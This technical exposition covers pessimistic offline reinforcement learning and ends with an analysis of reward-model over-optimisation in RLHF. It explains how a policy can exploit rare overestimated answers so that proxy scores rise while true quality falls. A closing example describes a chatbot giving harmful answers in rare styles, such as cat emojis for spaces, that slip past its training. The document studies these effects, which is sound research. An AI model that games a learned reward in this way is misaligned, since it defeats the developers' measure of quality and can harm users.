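### An example with unknown transitions

Suppose that in the two-route problem, each action can lead to a dead end with no further reward instead of its route. The learner knows all the rewards and everything that happens after the first step, but must estimate the chance of reaching each route. The next state is worth at most 1.2, so Hoeffding's inequality for two actions and δ = 0.1 gives the penalty 1.2 · √(log 40 / (2n)).

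| | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of reaching the route | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Successes in the data | 70 of 100 | 4 of 4 |
| True total, Q* | 1.500 | 1.000 |
| Estimated total | 1.440 | 1.500 |
| Penalty, Γ | 0.163 | 0.815 |
| Pessimistic total, Q⁻ | 1.277 | 0.685 |
| Imagined first reward, r⁻ | 0.377 | 0.185 |
| Deficit, e | 0.223 | 0.315 |

Without penalties, the learner takes b because of four lucky trials, and loses 0.5. With them it takes a and loses nothing.

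In the imagined problem, action a gives 0.377 at the first step instead of 0.6, then leads to route a with the true probability of 0.75. Its total is 0.377 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 1.277, which matches the learner's figure. The deficit of 0.223 is the penalty of 0.163 plus the 0.06 by which the estimate was too low. For b, the estimate was too high by 0.5, which cancels most of the penalty and leaves a deficit of 0.315. The theorem bounds the loss by 2 × 0.163 = 0.326. The gap between the actions is 0.5, which exceeds this bound, so the learner is guaranteed to choose a.

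Imagined rewards can be negative. If the data contained only one trial of b, and it succeeded, the penalty would be 1.63 and the score 1.50 − 1.63 = −0.13, which truncation raises to 0. The imagined reward would then be 0 − 0.5 × 1.0 = −0.5. Wang and colleagues allow for negative imagined rewards, and the values they use in the proof stay non-negative.

### When a penalty is too small

Suppose the learner subtracts only 0.2 from b's estimate. Action b then scores 1.300, just above a's 1.277, so the learner takes b and loses 0.5. The deficit on b is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the imagined reward exceeds the true one by 0.3. The middle inequality of the sandwich fails, and the planned value of 1.300 is no longer a lower bound on the true value of 1.000.

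The identity behind the sharper bound holds whatever the sign of the deficits, so loss ≤ D(π*) − D(π⁻) still holds. In this example, the bound is 0.223 + 0.3 = 0.523. In general, the loss is at most D(π*) plus the expected total overshoot along the learner's path, where the overshoot is the amount by which r⁻ exceeds r. This extra term is the part of the spurious correlation that the penalties fail to cover. An overshoot does no harm in a state that π⁻ never reaches, but it raises the score of every policy that goes there.

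Too small a penalty on the optimal path can also make the theorem's bound too low. If a's estimate were too low by 0.30 and its penalty were still 0.163, the deficit would be 0.463, and the learner could lose more than the theorem's figure of 0.326.

Many practical methods lower their estimates without proving that the condition holds. *A Tutorial* (2025) describes two of them. Clipped double Q-learning trains two estimates of the action value and uses the smaller one, although both may be too high. Conservative Q-learning adds a term to the training objective that lowers estimated values. According to the tutorial, the update rule leaves out the high-probability error region used by the theoretically analysed algorithm. Such methods may work well, but the theorem doesn't cover them unless someone shows that their estimates are low enough.

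### What the penalty saves

Jamieson compares this learner with one that plans on the estimated transitions without any penalty. Let G(π) be the expected total of Γ along the path of π, and π̂ the policy of the learner without penalties. The two bounds are

    without penalties:   loss ≤ 2 · G(π*) + 2 · G(π̂)
    with penalties:      loss ≤ 2 · G(π*)

When only the rewards were uncertain, subtracting the margins removed the term for the chosen policy but doubled the one for π*. Here the term for π* has a factor of two with or without penalties, so the penalties do not increase it. Without penalties, the proof bounds the transition error twice at each step of the optimal path, once for V* and once for the difference between V* and the learner's own values. With penalties, it bounds the error once, for V⁻, and the penalty contributes the second Γ.

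Both learners estimate the transitions equally well, but their errors matter on different paths. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes this difference in terms of data coverage. Its guarantees without pessimism require good data on every policy under consideration, whereas a pessimistic learner can compete with any single policy that the data cover well.

The data therefore don't have to come from a good policy. If a hospital's records contain many poor treatment decisions and enough good ones, the poor ones don't enter the bound, and the learned policy may do better than the doctors who produced the records.

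### Penalties in large problems

In a large problem, most states and actions never appear in the data, so counting visits is useless. Jin and colleagues work out the penalty for linear MDPs, in which the expected reward and the transition probabilities are linear in a known vector φ(s,a) of d features. The learner estimates B̂ by ridge regression (least squares with a small term that keeps the coefficients from growing too large) and uses

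    Γ_h(s,a) = β · √( φ(s,a)ᵀ Λ_h⁻¹ φ(s,a) )

where Λ_h is the sum of φφᵀ over the recorded visits at step h, plus the identity matrix. The penalty is small if the data contain many visits with similar features, even if they contain none to that exact state and action. With a separate feature for each state and action, it reduces to β/√(N + 1), where N is the number of visits.

The scale β is proportional to d·H, up to a logarithmic factor. Dividing the episodes among the steps reduces β to √d·H, but leaves each regression with only 1/H of the data. The division tightens the loss bound roughly when H is smaller than d.

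Rewards and transitions may also need different amounts of data. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Markov Decision Process*, study treatment for multiple sclerosis, where health records track treatments and tests closely but contain disability scores from only some visits. Their penalty adds one part for the reward to another for the transitions. Visits without a score still reduce the transition part, and the method does not need estimates of the missing scores. The condition on Γ limits only the total error, so the imagined reward can include both parts.

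### Is pessimism needed?

Jin and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any learning algorithm, there is a linear MDP and a way of collecting the data for which the ratio of the loss to the expected total of √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) along π* is on average at least a fixed constant. In their hard cases, only one decision matters, and it leads either to a state with reward 1 at every later step or to one with reward 0. The upper bound is 2β times the same total, so it matches the lower bound up to β and constants. Jin and colleagues conclude that pessimism is minimax optimal.

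Xiao and colleagues found that optimistic and neutral bandit rules are minimax optimal too, so minimax optimality does not single out pessimism. Their rules score an action with n observations by its average reward plus α/√n, where α is negative for pessimistic rules, zero for neutral ones and positive for optimistic ones. For fixed observation counts, the worst-case loss of any rule is at least of order 1/√n_min, where n_min is the smallest count. Each of their rules with α in a certain range around zero comes within a logarithmic factor of this bound.

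Two cases show why. One action has mean reward 0.5 and appears 10,000 times. The other appears once, and its mean is either 1 or 0. With unit noise and α = ±2.45, the expected losses are:

| Rule | Rare action better (mean 1) | Rare action worse (mean 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.486 | 0.001 |
| Highest average | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Optimistic | 0.001 | 0.486 |

One noisy observation can hardly distinguish the two cases. The pessimistic rule is nearly always right in one case and nearly always wrong in the other, and the optimistic rule does the reverse. The rule without any adjustment has the smallest worst-case loss on this pair. All three rules are equally good by the theorem's standard, which leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

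In the weighted criterion that favours pessimism, Xiao and colleagues divide the loss by the error of a good estimate of the best action's value, made by someone who already knows which action is best. In the left column, the best action has one observation, and its average is off by about 0.8. In the right column, it has 10,000, and its average is off by about 0.008. The largest ratio is 0.486/0.8, or about 0.6, for the pessimist, about 19 for the highest-average rule and about 61 for the optimist. They prove that the pessimist's ratio never exceeds a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the total number of observations. For some sequences of datasets, the ratios of the other two rules exceed this bound by a factor that grows without limit.

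Xiao and colleagues also interpret the result of Jin and colleagues as minimax optimality after weighting each problem by the uncertainty along the optimal policy, so the two papers don't contradict each other. The weighting gives less weight to a large loss when the best action is poorly measured, which is where a pessimist does badly. A decision maker who would regret missing a rarely tried but excellent action has no reason to accept this weighting.

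Another argument for pessimism is that its loss bound is small in more cases than optimism's. The pessimistic rule's bound is small if at least one good action is well measured, while the optimistic rule's bound is small if every action worse than some good action is well measured, which is a much stronger requirement. If a random half of ten actions have unlimited data and the rest have one observation each, the pessimistic rule has the smaller bound with probability at least 1 − 1/252, or 99.6%. This compares only bounds, but simulations by Xiao and colleagues support the result. With two actions, each rule did better half the time. As the number of actions grew, the pessimistic rule soon had the smallest loss in nearly all cases. The optimistic rule did better when the data contained many trials of bad actions and few of good ones.

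Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule is close to the best on every problem. Their proof uses two actions and rules that favour one or the other by a small margin. A rule that favours action 1 makes far fewer mistakes when action 1 is better, and no rule can favour both. This result matters less in practice than it might seem to, because it compares ratios of very small losses. With 100 observations of each action, the means in their construction are 1 and 0, and the rule that favours neither action errs with probability below one in a trillion.

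Pessimism is not always the best choice, even when the best action is well measured. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that if the best action makes up more than half of a bandit dataset, a learner can take the most frequent action, and its expected loss will fall exponentially with the amount of data, much faster than the bound guaranteed for pessimism. Very large penalties would make the pessimistic rule behave the same way, but they increase the loss when the best action is a smaller part of the data, and no single penalty setting is optimal in both situations. With two or more states and one decision in each, however, they prove that pessimism is optimal up to logarithmic factors whether or not the data come mostly from an expert.

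Recent surveys mostly treat pessimism as the standard approach. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls optimism counterproductive when the learner cannot collect new data, although it says that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly measured regions even where their true value might be high. *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) reports an earlier observation that diverse data with good coverage may reduce the need for pessimism. That fits the bounds, since 2·G(π̂) is small when every policy is well measured. *A Tutorial* mentions feature normalisation and periodic resetting of networks as possible substitutes for the usual ways of restraining value estimates. Those techniques address errors in training a network but cannot supply observations of actions missing from the data.

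## How much data a gap saves

A pessimistic learner's penalties shrink as its dataset grows, so each bound on the loss gives a number of episodes that is enough to bring the loss below a target ε. That number depends on the gap and on how well the data cover the states and actions that an optimal policy visits.

### Two measures of coverage

Let μ be the policy that collected the data and d^μ its visit probabilities. Wang and colleagues measure coverage in two ways:

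    C*    = max  d^π*_h(s,a) / d^μ_h(s,a)
    P_min = min  d^μ_h(s,a)   over every (h,s,a) that π* visits

If there are several optimal policies, both constants take the worst case over all of them. C* is large when an optimal policy often visits something that the data rarely contain. P_min is small when the data rarely contain something that an optimal policy visits, even if that policy rarely visits it.

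Suppose the data collector in the two-route problem takes route a in a quarter of the episodes. Then C* = 4 and P_min = 0.25. Now add the closed road, which appears once in 100 trips on route a, and suppose the collector always takes the good detour. C* is still 4, but P_min falls to 0.0025. In general, C* is at most 1/P_min. If the data come from a unique optimal policy, C* is 1, but P_min can be arbitrarily small.

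### The rates

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. The third column gives a number of episodes that is enough for a pessimistic learner to succeed with high probability. The fourth gives a number that every algorithm needs on at least one problem of the stated kind.

| Goal | Assumptions | Enough | Necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at most ε | C* finite | H³SC*/ε² | H³SC*/ε² |
| Loss at most ε | C* finite, gap_min > 0 | H⁴SC*/(ε·gap_min) | H²SC*/(ε·gap_min) |
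| Exactly optimal policy | P_min > 0, gap_min > 0 | H³/(P_min·gap_min²) | H/(P_min·gap_min²) |

The first row comes from earlier work, and Wang and colleagues prove the other two. All three upper bounds hold for the same version of pessimistic value iteration.

To see where 1/ε² comes from, write d for d^π*_h(s). In K episodes, the optimal action in state s appears at step h about K·d^μ times, which is at least K·d/C*. The penalty after n visits is about H/√n, so the deficit is at most about H·√(C*/(K·d)). The plain bound then gives, up to constants and logarithms,

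    loss ≤ Σ_h Σ_s d · H·√(C*/(K·d)) = H·√(C*/K) · Σ_h Σ_s √d ≤ H²·√(SC*/K)

The last inequality holds because the square roots of S probabilities sum to at most √S when the probabilities sum to 1. Reducing the loss to ε therefore takes about H⁴SC*/ε² episodes. Basing the penalty on the variance of the next state's value instead of its range removes one factor of H.

With a gap, the earlier bound in squared deficits applies. Each squared deficit is about H²C*/(K·d), so

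    loss ≤ (H/gap_min) · Σ_h Σ_s d · H²C*/(K·d) = H⁴SC*/(K·gap_min)

again up to constants and logarithms. Ten times as much data now cuts the bound to a tenth, where the plain bound would fall only to about a third. The visit probability d cancels, so a rare state can contribute as much to this bound as a common one. It matters less to the loss, but the data on it are thinner in the same proportion.

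The policy is exactly optimal if the deficit at each step of the optimal path is below gap_min/H. With a penalty of H/√n, this takes about H⁴/gap_min² visits to each state-action pair that an optimal policy uses. The rarest of these pairs appears about K·P_min times, so K must be about H⁴/(P_min·gap_min²), which doesn't depend on the target ε. The variance-based penalty again saves a factor of H.

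P_min has to cover every optimal policy because of the problem with ties described earlier. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the data fully cover one of two equally good routes, but that route has fewer observations and noisier rewards, so its penalty is larger. With probability above one half, the learner takes the other route and makes a mistake in a state where the data contain only the worse action.

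### Rare states keep the rate at 1/ε

A gap doesn't improve the rate beyond 1/ε when only C* is known, because some decisions may arise too rarely to learn. Suppose an episode has probability p of starting in a state with two actions whose values differ by g, and no other decision matters. It takes about 1/g² observations to tell the actions apart, so it takes about 1/(p·g²) episodes. A learner with far fewer episodes can only guess, which loses p·g/2 on average.

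For any target ε, there is a problem of this kind with p = 2ε/g. In that problem, guessing loses ε, and learning the answer takes about 1/(2εg) episodes. With g = 0.2, learning takes about 2,500 episodes for ε = 0.001 and 25,000 for ε = 0.0001.

Wang and colleagues' lower bound combines many such decisions. With total probability λ, an episode starts in one of S uncertain states. At each of H steps, the decision maker leaves with probability 1/H, either for a good state worth H or a bad state worth nothing. One of two candidate actions raises the chance of reaching the good state by τ/H, so the gap is τ. The better candidate can differ between steps and states, and the data collector takes each candidate with probability 1/C*.

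The learner thus faces H·S separate bandit problems. Each needs about H/τ² observations of the candidate actions, because only one attempt in H ends in the good or the bad state. Collecting them takes about HSC*/(λτ²) episodes, and a learner with far fewer episodes has a loss of order λHτ. Choosing λ so that this loss equals ε gives H²SC*/(ετ), the lower bound in the second row. Fixing λ at 1/3 gives the lower bound in the third row.

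This argument uses problems whose uncertain states become rarer as ε falls. In any single finite problem, P_min is fixed, so if the data cover the optimal policies, the loss is zero with high probability once there is enough data. The 1/ε rate is the best guarantee that holds for every problem with the same C* and gap, but the loss in a single problem may fall much faster.

### When the gap bound is smaller

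Dividing the first two upper bounds shows that the gap bound is smaller than the ordinary bound only when the target ε is below gap_min/H. With H = 10 and gap_min = 0.2, ε has to be below 0.02, in a problem where the total reward can be as high as 10.

Wang and colleagues reduce this disadvantage when P_min is also positive. Their variance-based threshold gives

    H³SC*/(ε·gap_min) + H/P_min

which beats the ordinary bound from about ε = gap_min downwards if the second term is small. The next table gives the bounds in millions of episodes for H = 10, S = 20, C* = 4, gap_min = 0.2 and P_min = 0.00001. With constants and logarithms left out, only the comparison between them means anything.

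| Target ε | No gap | Gap and C* | Gap, C* and P_min | Exactly optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 40 | 5 | 2,500 |
| 0.02 | 200 | 200 | 21 | 2,500 |
| 0.001 | 80,000 | 4,000 | 401 | 2,500 |

The last column depends heavily on P_min. If P_min were 0.001, the bound in that column would require 25 million episodes for an exactly optimal policy, fewer than the first two bounds require for a loss of 0.02. The bound with the gap and C* alone is the smallest of the three main bounds for some ε only if P_min is below 1/(H²SC*), which is 0.000125 here. That bound is most useful when an optimal policy depends on something very rare.

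The saving may actually start at a larger ε, because the lower bounds would allow a gap to help once ε is below H·gap_min, which is 2 in this example. Wang and colleagues leave the remaining factor of H² between their upper and lower bounds as an open question.

### Linear models

Earlier, Hu, Kallus and Uehara (2021), in *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used the margin condition to obtain fast rates for discounted problems. If the margin exponent is 1 and estimated action values are off by about 1/√n everywhere, the loss falls as 1/n. They show that the exponent is 1 when Q* is linear in features of the state and the policies' visits do not concentrate too heavily on any small region of feature space.

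A finite problem has a constant gap. A wrong choice requires an estimation error of at least half that gap, and the probability of such an error falls exponentially with n, so the bound on the loss does too. Wang and colleagues report that the number of samples required grows as log(1/ε)/(P²·gap_min²), where P is the smallest probability of any state and action in the data. The data must therefore cover bad actions as well as good ones.

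Wang and colleagues' bound for an exactly optimal policy has no log(1/ε), partly because they state it for a learner that succeeds with probability 1 − δ. The number of episodes grows with log(1/δ), and to keep the expected loss below ε, one would set δ to about ε/H, which would bring back the log(1/ε). The substantial improvement is that their data need to cover only what optimal policies do.

Nguyen-Tang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, combine this weaker coverage with linear MDPs with d features. They change pessimistic value iteration in two ways. The learner may choose only actions that the data collector could have taken, and it runs repeatedly on parts of the dataset to produce a collection of policies. Their bounds on the loss after K episodes, up to logarithms, are

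    without a gap:   H²·d^(3/2)·κ / √K
    with a gap:      d³·H⁵·κ³ / (gap_min·K)

where κ is a coverage constant similar to C*. With its logarithm, the second rate is log K/K. Their lower bound, of order H²κ/(gap_min·K) when κ is the same at every step, has the same dependence on K and the gap. The data collector may also adapt its choices to earlier episodes, which the analysis of Wang and colleagues doesn't allow.

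The second bound is smaller than the first only once both are below gap_min/(Hκ). With H = 10, gap_min = 0.2 and κ = 2, this value is 0.01, so the faster rate again matters only when the target loss is small. Under stronger conditions, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues prove that the loss is exactly zero once K passes a finite threshold. This result requires that the optimal actions be unique, and that the features of optimal actions in the states the data reach be suitably related to those in the states an optimal policy reaches.

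Learners that explore face a similar limit. Zhang and colleagues prove that in some linear MDPs, a learner's total expected loss over K episodes is at least of order dH³·log K/gap_min if K is large enough. The average loss per episode therefore falls no faster than log K/K.

### When only Q* is linear

These results need more than a gap and a linear Q*. In a linear MDP, the expected value of the next state is linear in the features for any value function the learner estimates, so the learner can run one regression per step. If only Q* is linear, the regression may fail whenever the estimated values differ from the optimal ones.

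In *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) prove that a planner can need a number of queries exponential in either d or H in the worst case. This holds even if the planner has a generative model, which is a simulator that can start from any state and action. Their hard problems have a huge number of actions, one of which is better than the rest, but its advantage at the last step is exponentially small.

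A constant gap removes that difficulty if the simulator remains available. The planner can query the last step directly, estimate the linear function well enough to identify the best actions there, and then work backwards. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, show that the same gap does not help enough when the learner has to play each episode from the start:

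| Smallest gap | Simulator that starts anywhere | Episodes from the start only |
|---|---|---|
| May be tiny | Exponential | Exponential |
| At least a constant | Polynomial | Exponential |

In these hard problems, one secret action is best in almost every state. Every other action ends the useful part of the episode with probability at least 1/2, and its rewards before the last step give no information about which action is the secret one. To find out, the learner must either try the secret action or survive to the last step. With d features there are about e^(d/288) actions, so a million actions require about 4,000 features, and the chance of surviving H steps is at most 2^−(H−1). To have even a 0.1 probability of finding a policy that loses at most 0.05, the learner needs a number of episodes exponential in the smaller of d and H.

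Neither lower bound is specifically about fixed datasets, but Weisz and colleagues cite a concurrent result giving a similar exponential bound for offline learning when Q* is linear.

### Fast rates from KL regularisation

Changing the objective can give a 1/ε rate without any gap. A KL-regularised learner maximises its expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of its policy from a fixed reference policy π_ref. The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and β is called the temperature. In the training of language models, the reference is usually the model before reinforcement learning. For a single decision, the best policy under this objective is

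    π_β(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β)

This policy changes smoothly with the rewards, whereas an unregularised planner switches abruptly between actions. With two actions and an error of x in the estimated difference between their rewards, the loss in the regularised objective is at most x²/(8β). Since x shrinks as 1/√n, the loss shrinks as 1/n, even if the actions are nearly tied.

In the two-route problem with β = 0.3 and a reference policy that chooses each route with equal probability, the regularised optimum takes route a with probability 0.73 and earns 1.719 on average, 0.081 less than V*. If the estimated difference between the routes is wrong by 0.1, the learner loses at most 0.0042 of regularised value. More data can reduce that loss but not the 0.081 shortfall, which comes from the regularised objective.

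Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, finds the rate for discounted problems with a simulator. Let H stand for 1/(1 − γ). Up to logarithms, the learner needs

    S·A·H³ / (ε · max{ε, β})

samples, and no algorithm can do better when ε is small enough. Once ε is below β, the temperature occupies the place that gap_min has in the gap bounds. A designer can choose β, but a larger β also moves the regularised optimum further from the policy that earns the most reward. In Liu's simulations with H = 40, the loss fell as 1/√N until N, the number of samples per state and action, was about H³/β², and as 1/N after that.

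The faster rate does not carry over to the original objective. With a uniform reference, the regularised optimum can fall short of V* by as much as β·H·log A, so β has to be about ε/(H·log A) to reach an unregularised loss of ε. The max in Liu's formula is then ε, and the rate is 1/ε² again. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (2026) uses a similar conversion for a wider family of regularisers, for which the shortfall is also proportional to the temperature.

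Offline learning adds a coverage constant. Early analyses either had a 1/ε² rate or required data on every policy, and *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for $f$-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) explains that some of them lost the faster rate because the KL term cancelled out of the proof. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, now give nearly matching upper and lower bounds for bandits with S contexts and A actions. Their learner subtracts a penalty from each average reward and puts the result into the formula for π_β. With C the largest ratio of π_β to π_ref, its loss after n observations is about

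    SAC/(βn)      if β is above √(SAC/n)
    √(SAC/n)      if β is below it

The data come from π_ref, so C is finite, but when rewards lie between 0 and 1 it can be as large as e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) finds the same two regimes when the KL divergence is taken in the opposite direction.

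For problems with many steps, Liu's *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) uses the same device as Wang and colleagues, an imagined problem with the true transitions and lower rewards. Let Z be the total deficit along one episode. Then

    regularised loss ≤ E*[Z] − Ê[Z]
                     ≤ 2 · E*[ min{ Z²/β, Z } ]

where E* averages over episodes of the regularised optimum and Ê over episodes of the learned policy. The first line is the sharper bound, D(π*) − D(π⁻), for the new objective. The second is quadratic in the deficit, as the thresholded bound was, but with β in place of a gap.

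The resulting rate is S·A·C·H³/(βε) when the temperature β is at least 1.4H, which matches Liu's lower bound up to logarithms. At these temperatures, the optimal policy never gives an action more than about twice its reference probability, so the result covers only modest changes to the reference policy. At lower temperatures, Liu proves a rate that scales as H⁴, or as H³ once every relevant state and action has enough data.

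Pessimism can still matter under this objective. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) proves 1/ε rates for finite-horizon problems both with and without penalties, but the bound without penalties has an extra factor of H·e^(H(H+1)/β). For H = 10 and β = 10, the exponential alone is about 60,000.

That factor may not just reflect a loose proof, because Liu also constructs a problem in which a learner without penalties does badly. The reference policy takes one good action half the time and divides the other half among about n/H worse actions, so each of those appears about once in the data. Some of them succeed on their only trial and look perfect. At low temperatures, the learner without penalties gives these actions too much probability and loses at least about 9% of the maximum total reward. The pessimistic learner's loss tends to zero as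 the data grow. Liu doesn't know whether penalties are needed at high temperatures, where the reference policy restrains the learner more strongly.

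## Why a learned reward model can fail when it is optimised

In offline reinforcement learning, large enough penalties keep the learner's rewards below the true ones. Developers of language models usually have no such guarantee when they optimise against a reward model, a learned function used in place of human judgement. The loss bounds show how a reward model can be accurate on its own data and still lead to a bad policy.

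### From human comparisons to a policy

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual procedure, known as RLHF. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good answers written by people, which gives the reference policy π_ref. They then sample pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people which is better, because comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. In the standard model of these choices, the Bradley–Terry model, a person who sees prompt x prefers answer y to answer y′ with probability

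    P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x,y) − r(x,y′)]))

If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 raises it to 73% and a lead of 3 to 95%.

Developers usually build the reward model r̂ by replacing the output layer of a pretrained language model with one that produces a single number. They train it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A reinforcement learning algorithm then optimises the policy for the KL-regularised objective of the previous section, with r̂ as the reward and temperature β.

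Many analyses treat answering a prompt as a one-step problem. The prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and the episode ends after the reward. This suits the data, because people judge complete answers and the next prompt in the dataset doesn't depend on the previous answer. Writing an answer token by token is also a finite-horizon problem, but the next state is the text so far plus the new token, so the transitions are known and only the reward is uncertain. The one-step view is less suitable for long conversations, or for agents whose actions change what they see next.

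### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation is the stage at which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of expensive human judges. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimised policies against the proxies, using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold score. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the initial policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

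With both methods the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score was close to

    best-of-n:                d · (α − b·d)
    reinforcement learning:   d · (α − b·log d)

where α and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2b) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

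Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty acted like stopping earlier and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings. The gold model stands in for people, so the experiments leave out any difference between what judges choose and what they want.

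Later work found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a policy using a language model that scored answers against written criteria. On medical questions, this judge's score rose to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 of 600 and then declined. A fixed bias in either judge would shift its scores but would not make one judge's score fall as the other's rose. Leaving out a random half of the criteria at each training step reduced the decline but did not prevent it. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 16.4 points from its peak with this change and 21.5 points without it.

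A common remedy is to repeat the procedure, collecting new comparisons of the latest policy's answers. If α and b stay the same in every round, the formula of Gao and colleagues predicts that splitting a distance d into k rounds adds b·d·log k to the final gold score. Going from two rounds to four would raise the score only as much as going from one to two.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and much smaller proxies and policies. At KL divergences above about 200, the first-round policy's gold score fell below zero, while the fourth-round policies stayed above it. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training each reward model on all the comparisons so far and restarting the policy from π_ref worked best.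 Policies that continued from an over-optimised predecessor had trouble recovering.

### Where the bounds place the failure

Write δ(x,y) = r̂(x,y) − r(x,y) for the amount by which the reward model overstates an answer. Let y* be the best answer to a prompt and ŷ the answer with the highest score. The three-part split of the loss then gives

    loss ≤ E_x[ δ(x,ŷ) − δ(x,y*) ]

The bound depends on the errors at two answers per prompt, whereas training controls an average error over the answers in the data, which typically come from π_ref. An error at ŷ counts fully in the bound, but its weight in the training average is only π_ref(ŷ|x), which may be tiny. The optimiser also favours answers whose rewards the model overestimates, as it does whenever estimated rewards can be too high.

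Random noise alone need not make true quality fall. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy that equals a normally distributed gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the reward and noise have the same variance, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of gold reward on average. The proxy overestimates the gains, but the gold reward never declines. They therefore attribute the observed decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, where its scores are no longer reliable.

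### One answer in 10,000

Suppose π_ref gives equal probability to 10,000 answers to a prompt. Of these, 1,000 are good, with reward 1, and 8,999 are ordinary, with reward 0.5. One is bad, with reward 0, but the reward model gives it a score of 2. The other scores equal the true rewards.

The average error is 2/10,000 = 0.0002. The bad answer appears in only one random pair in 5,000, so the model orders at least 99.98% of pairs correctly. Even with 300 pairs for this prompt, the chance that the data contain the bad answer is about 6%. But a policy that maximises the score always gives the bad answer and loses 1, the maximum possible loss.

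With a KL penalty, the policy gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r̂/β). Lowering β makes the optimisation stronger:

| β | KL divergence | Probability of the bad answer | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.002 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 1.08 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 0.15 | 3.54 | 0.37 | 1.30 | 0.55 |
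| 0.1 | 8.69 | 0.95 | 1.95 | 0.04 |

One wrong score in 10,000 is enough to produce an over-optimisation curve. If that score were correct, the policy at β = 0.1 would earn 0.97.

Best-of-n does much better here than the KL-regularised policy, whose average true reward is at most 0.73 for any β. With n = 100, the bad answer is among the draws 1% of the time, and the average true reward is 0.99. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so the result would be the same if the bad answer scored 200 instead of 2. With n = 10,000, however, the bad answer is among the draws 63% of the time, and the average true reward falls to 0.37.

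*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example with three answers, where the answer with a baseline probability of 2% has the highest score and the lowest true quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites work in which some imperfect proxies lead to steady improvement and others to immediate decline, rather than a rise and then a fall.

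### What a low test error guarantees

In a one-step problem with one prompt and true rewards between 0 and 1, suppose the true reward of the chosen answer ŷ is at least L below that of the best answer y*. By the bound above, the absolute errors at ŷ and y* add up to at least L. If every answer has probability at least p_min in the data, the average test error is at least p_min · L, so an average test error below p_min · L guarantees a loss below L.

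*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for discounted problems with many states. The permitted test error is again proportional to the smallest probability of any state-action pair under the data distribution, and no condition of this form could permit an error more than √2 times as large. In the 10,000-answer example, p_min is 0.0001, so the error of 0.0002 is too large for the result to guarantee anything. Real answers have far lower probabilities. An answer of 100 tokens, each with probability 1/2, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, and nobody can measure a test error that small.

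Fluri and colleagues show that when the permitted test error ε is fixed in advance, a reward model can have low error and still lead to a policy with high regret, which they call an error-regret mismatch. Regret is the loss divided by the difference between the best and worst possible values. Suppose some policy has a regret of at least L, and the states and actions it visits have a total probability below ε in the data distribution. A reward model can then be exact everywhere else and give this policy the highest score, with an average error still below ε.

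Sometimes no dataset can rule this out. If more than 1/ε bad policies visit entirely separate states and actions, the states and actions visited by at least one of those policies must have a total probability below ε in the data. For ε = 0.01, 101 such policies are enough. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri illustrates this with a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. The chatbot could give a harmful answer in many styles, for example with a cat emoji in place of every space, and some of these styles will hardly appear in the training data.

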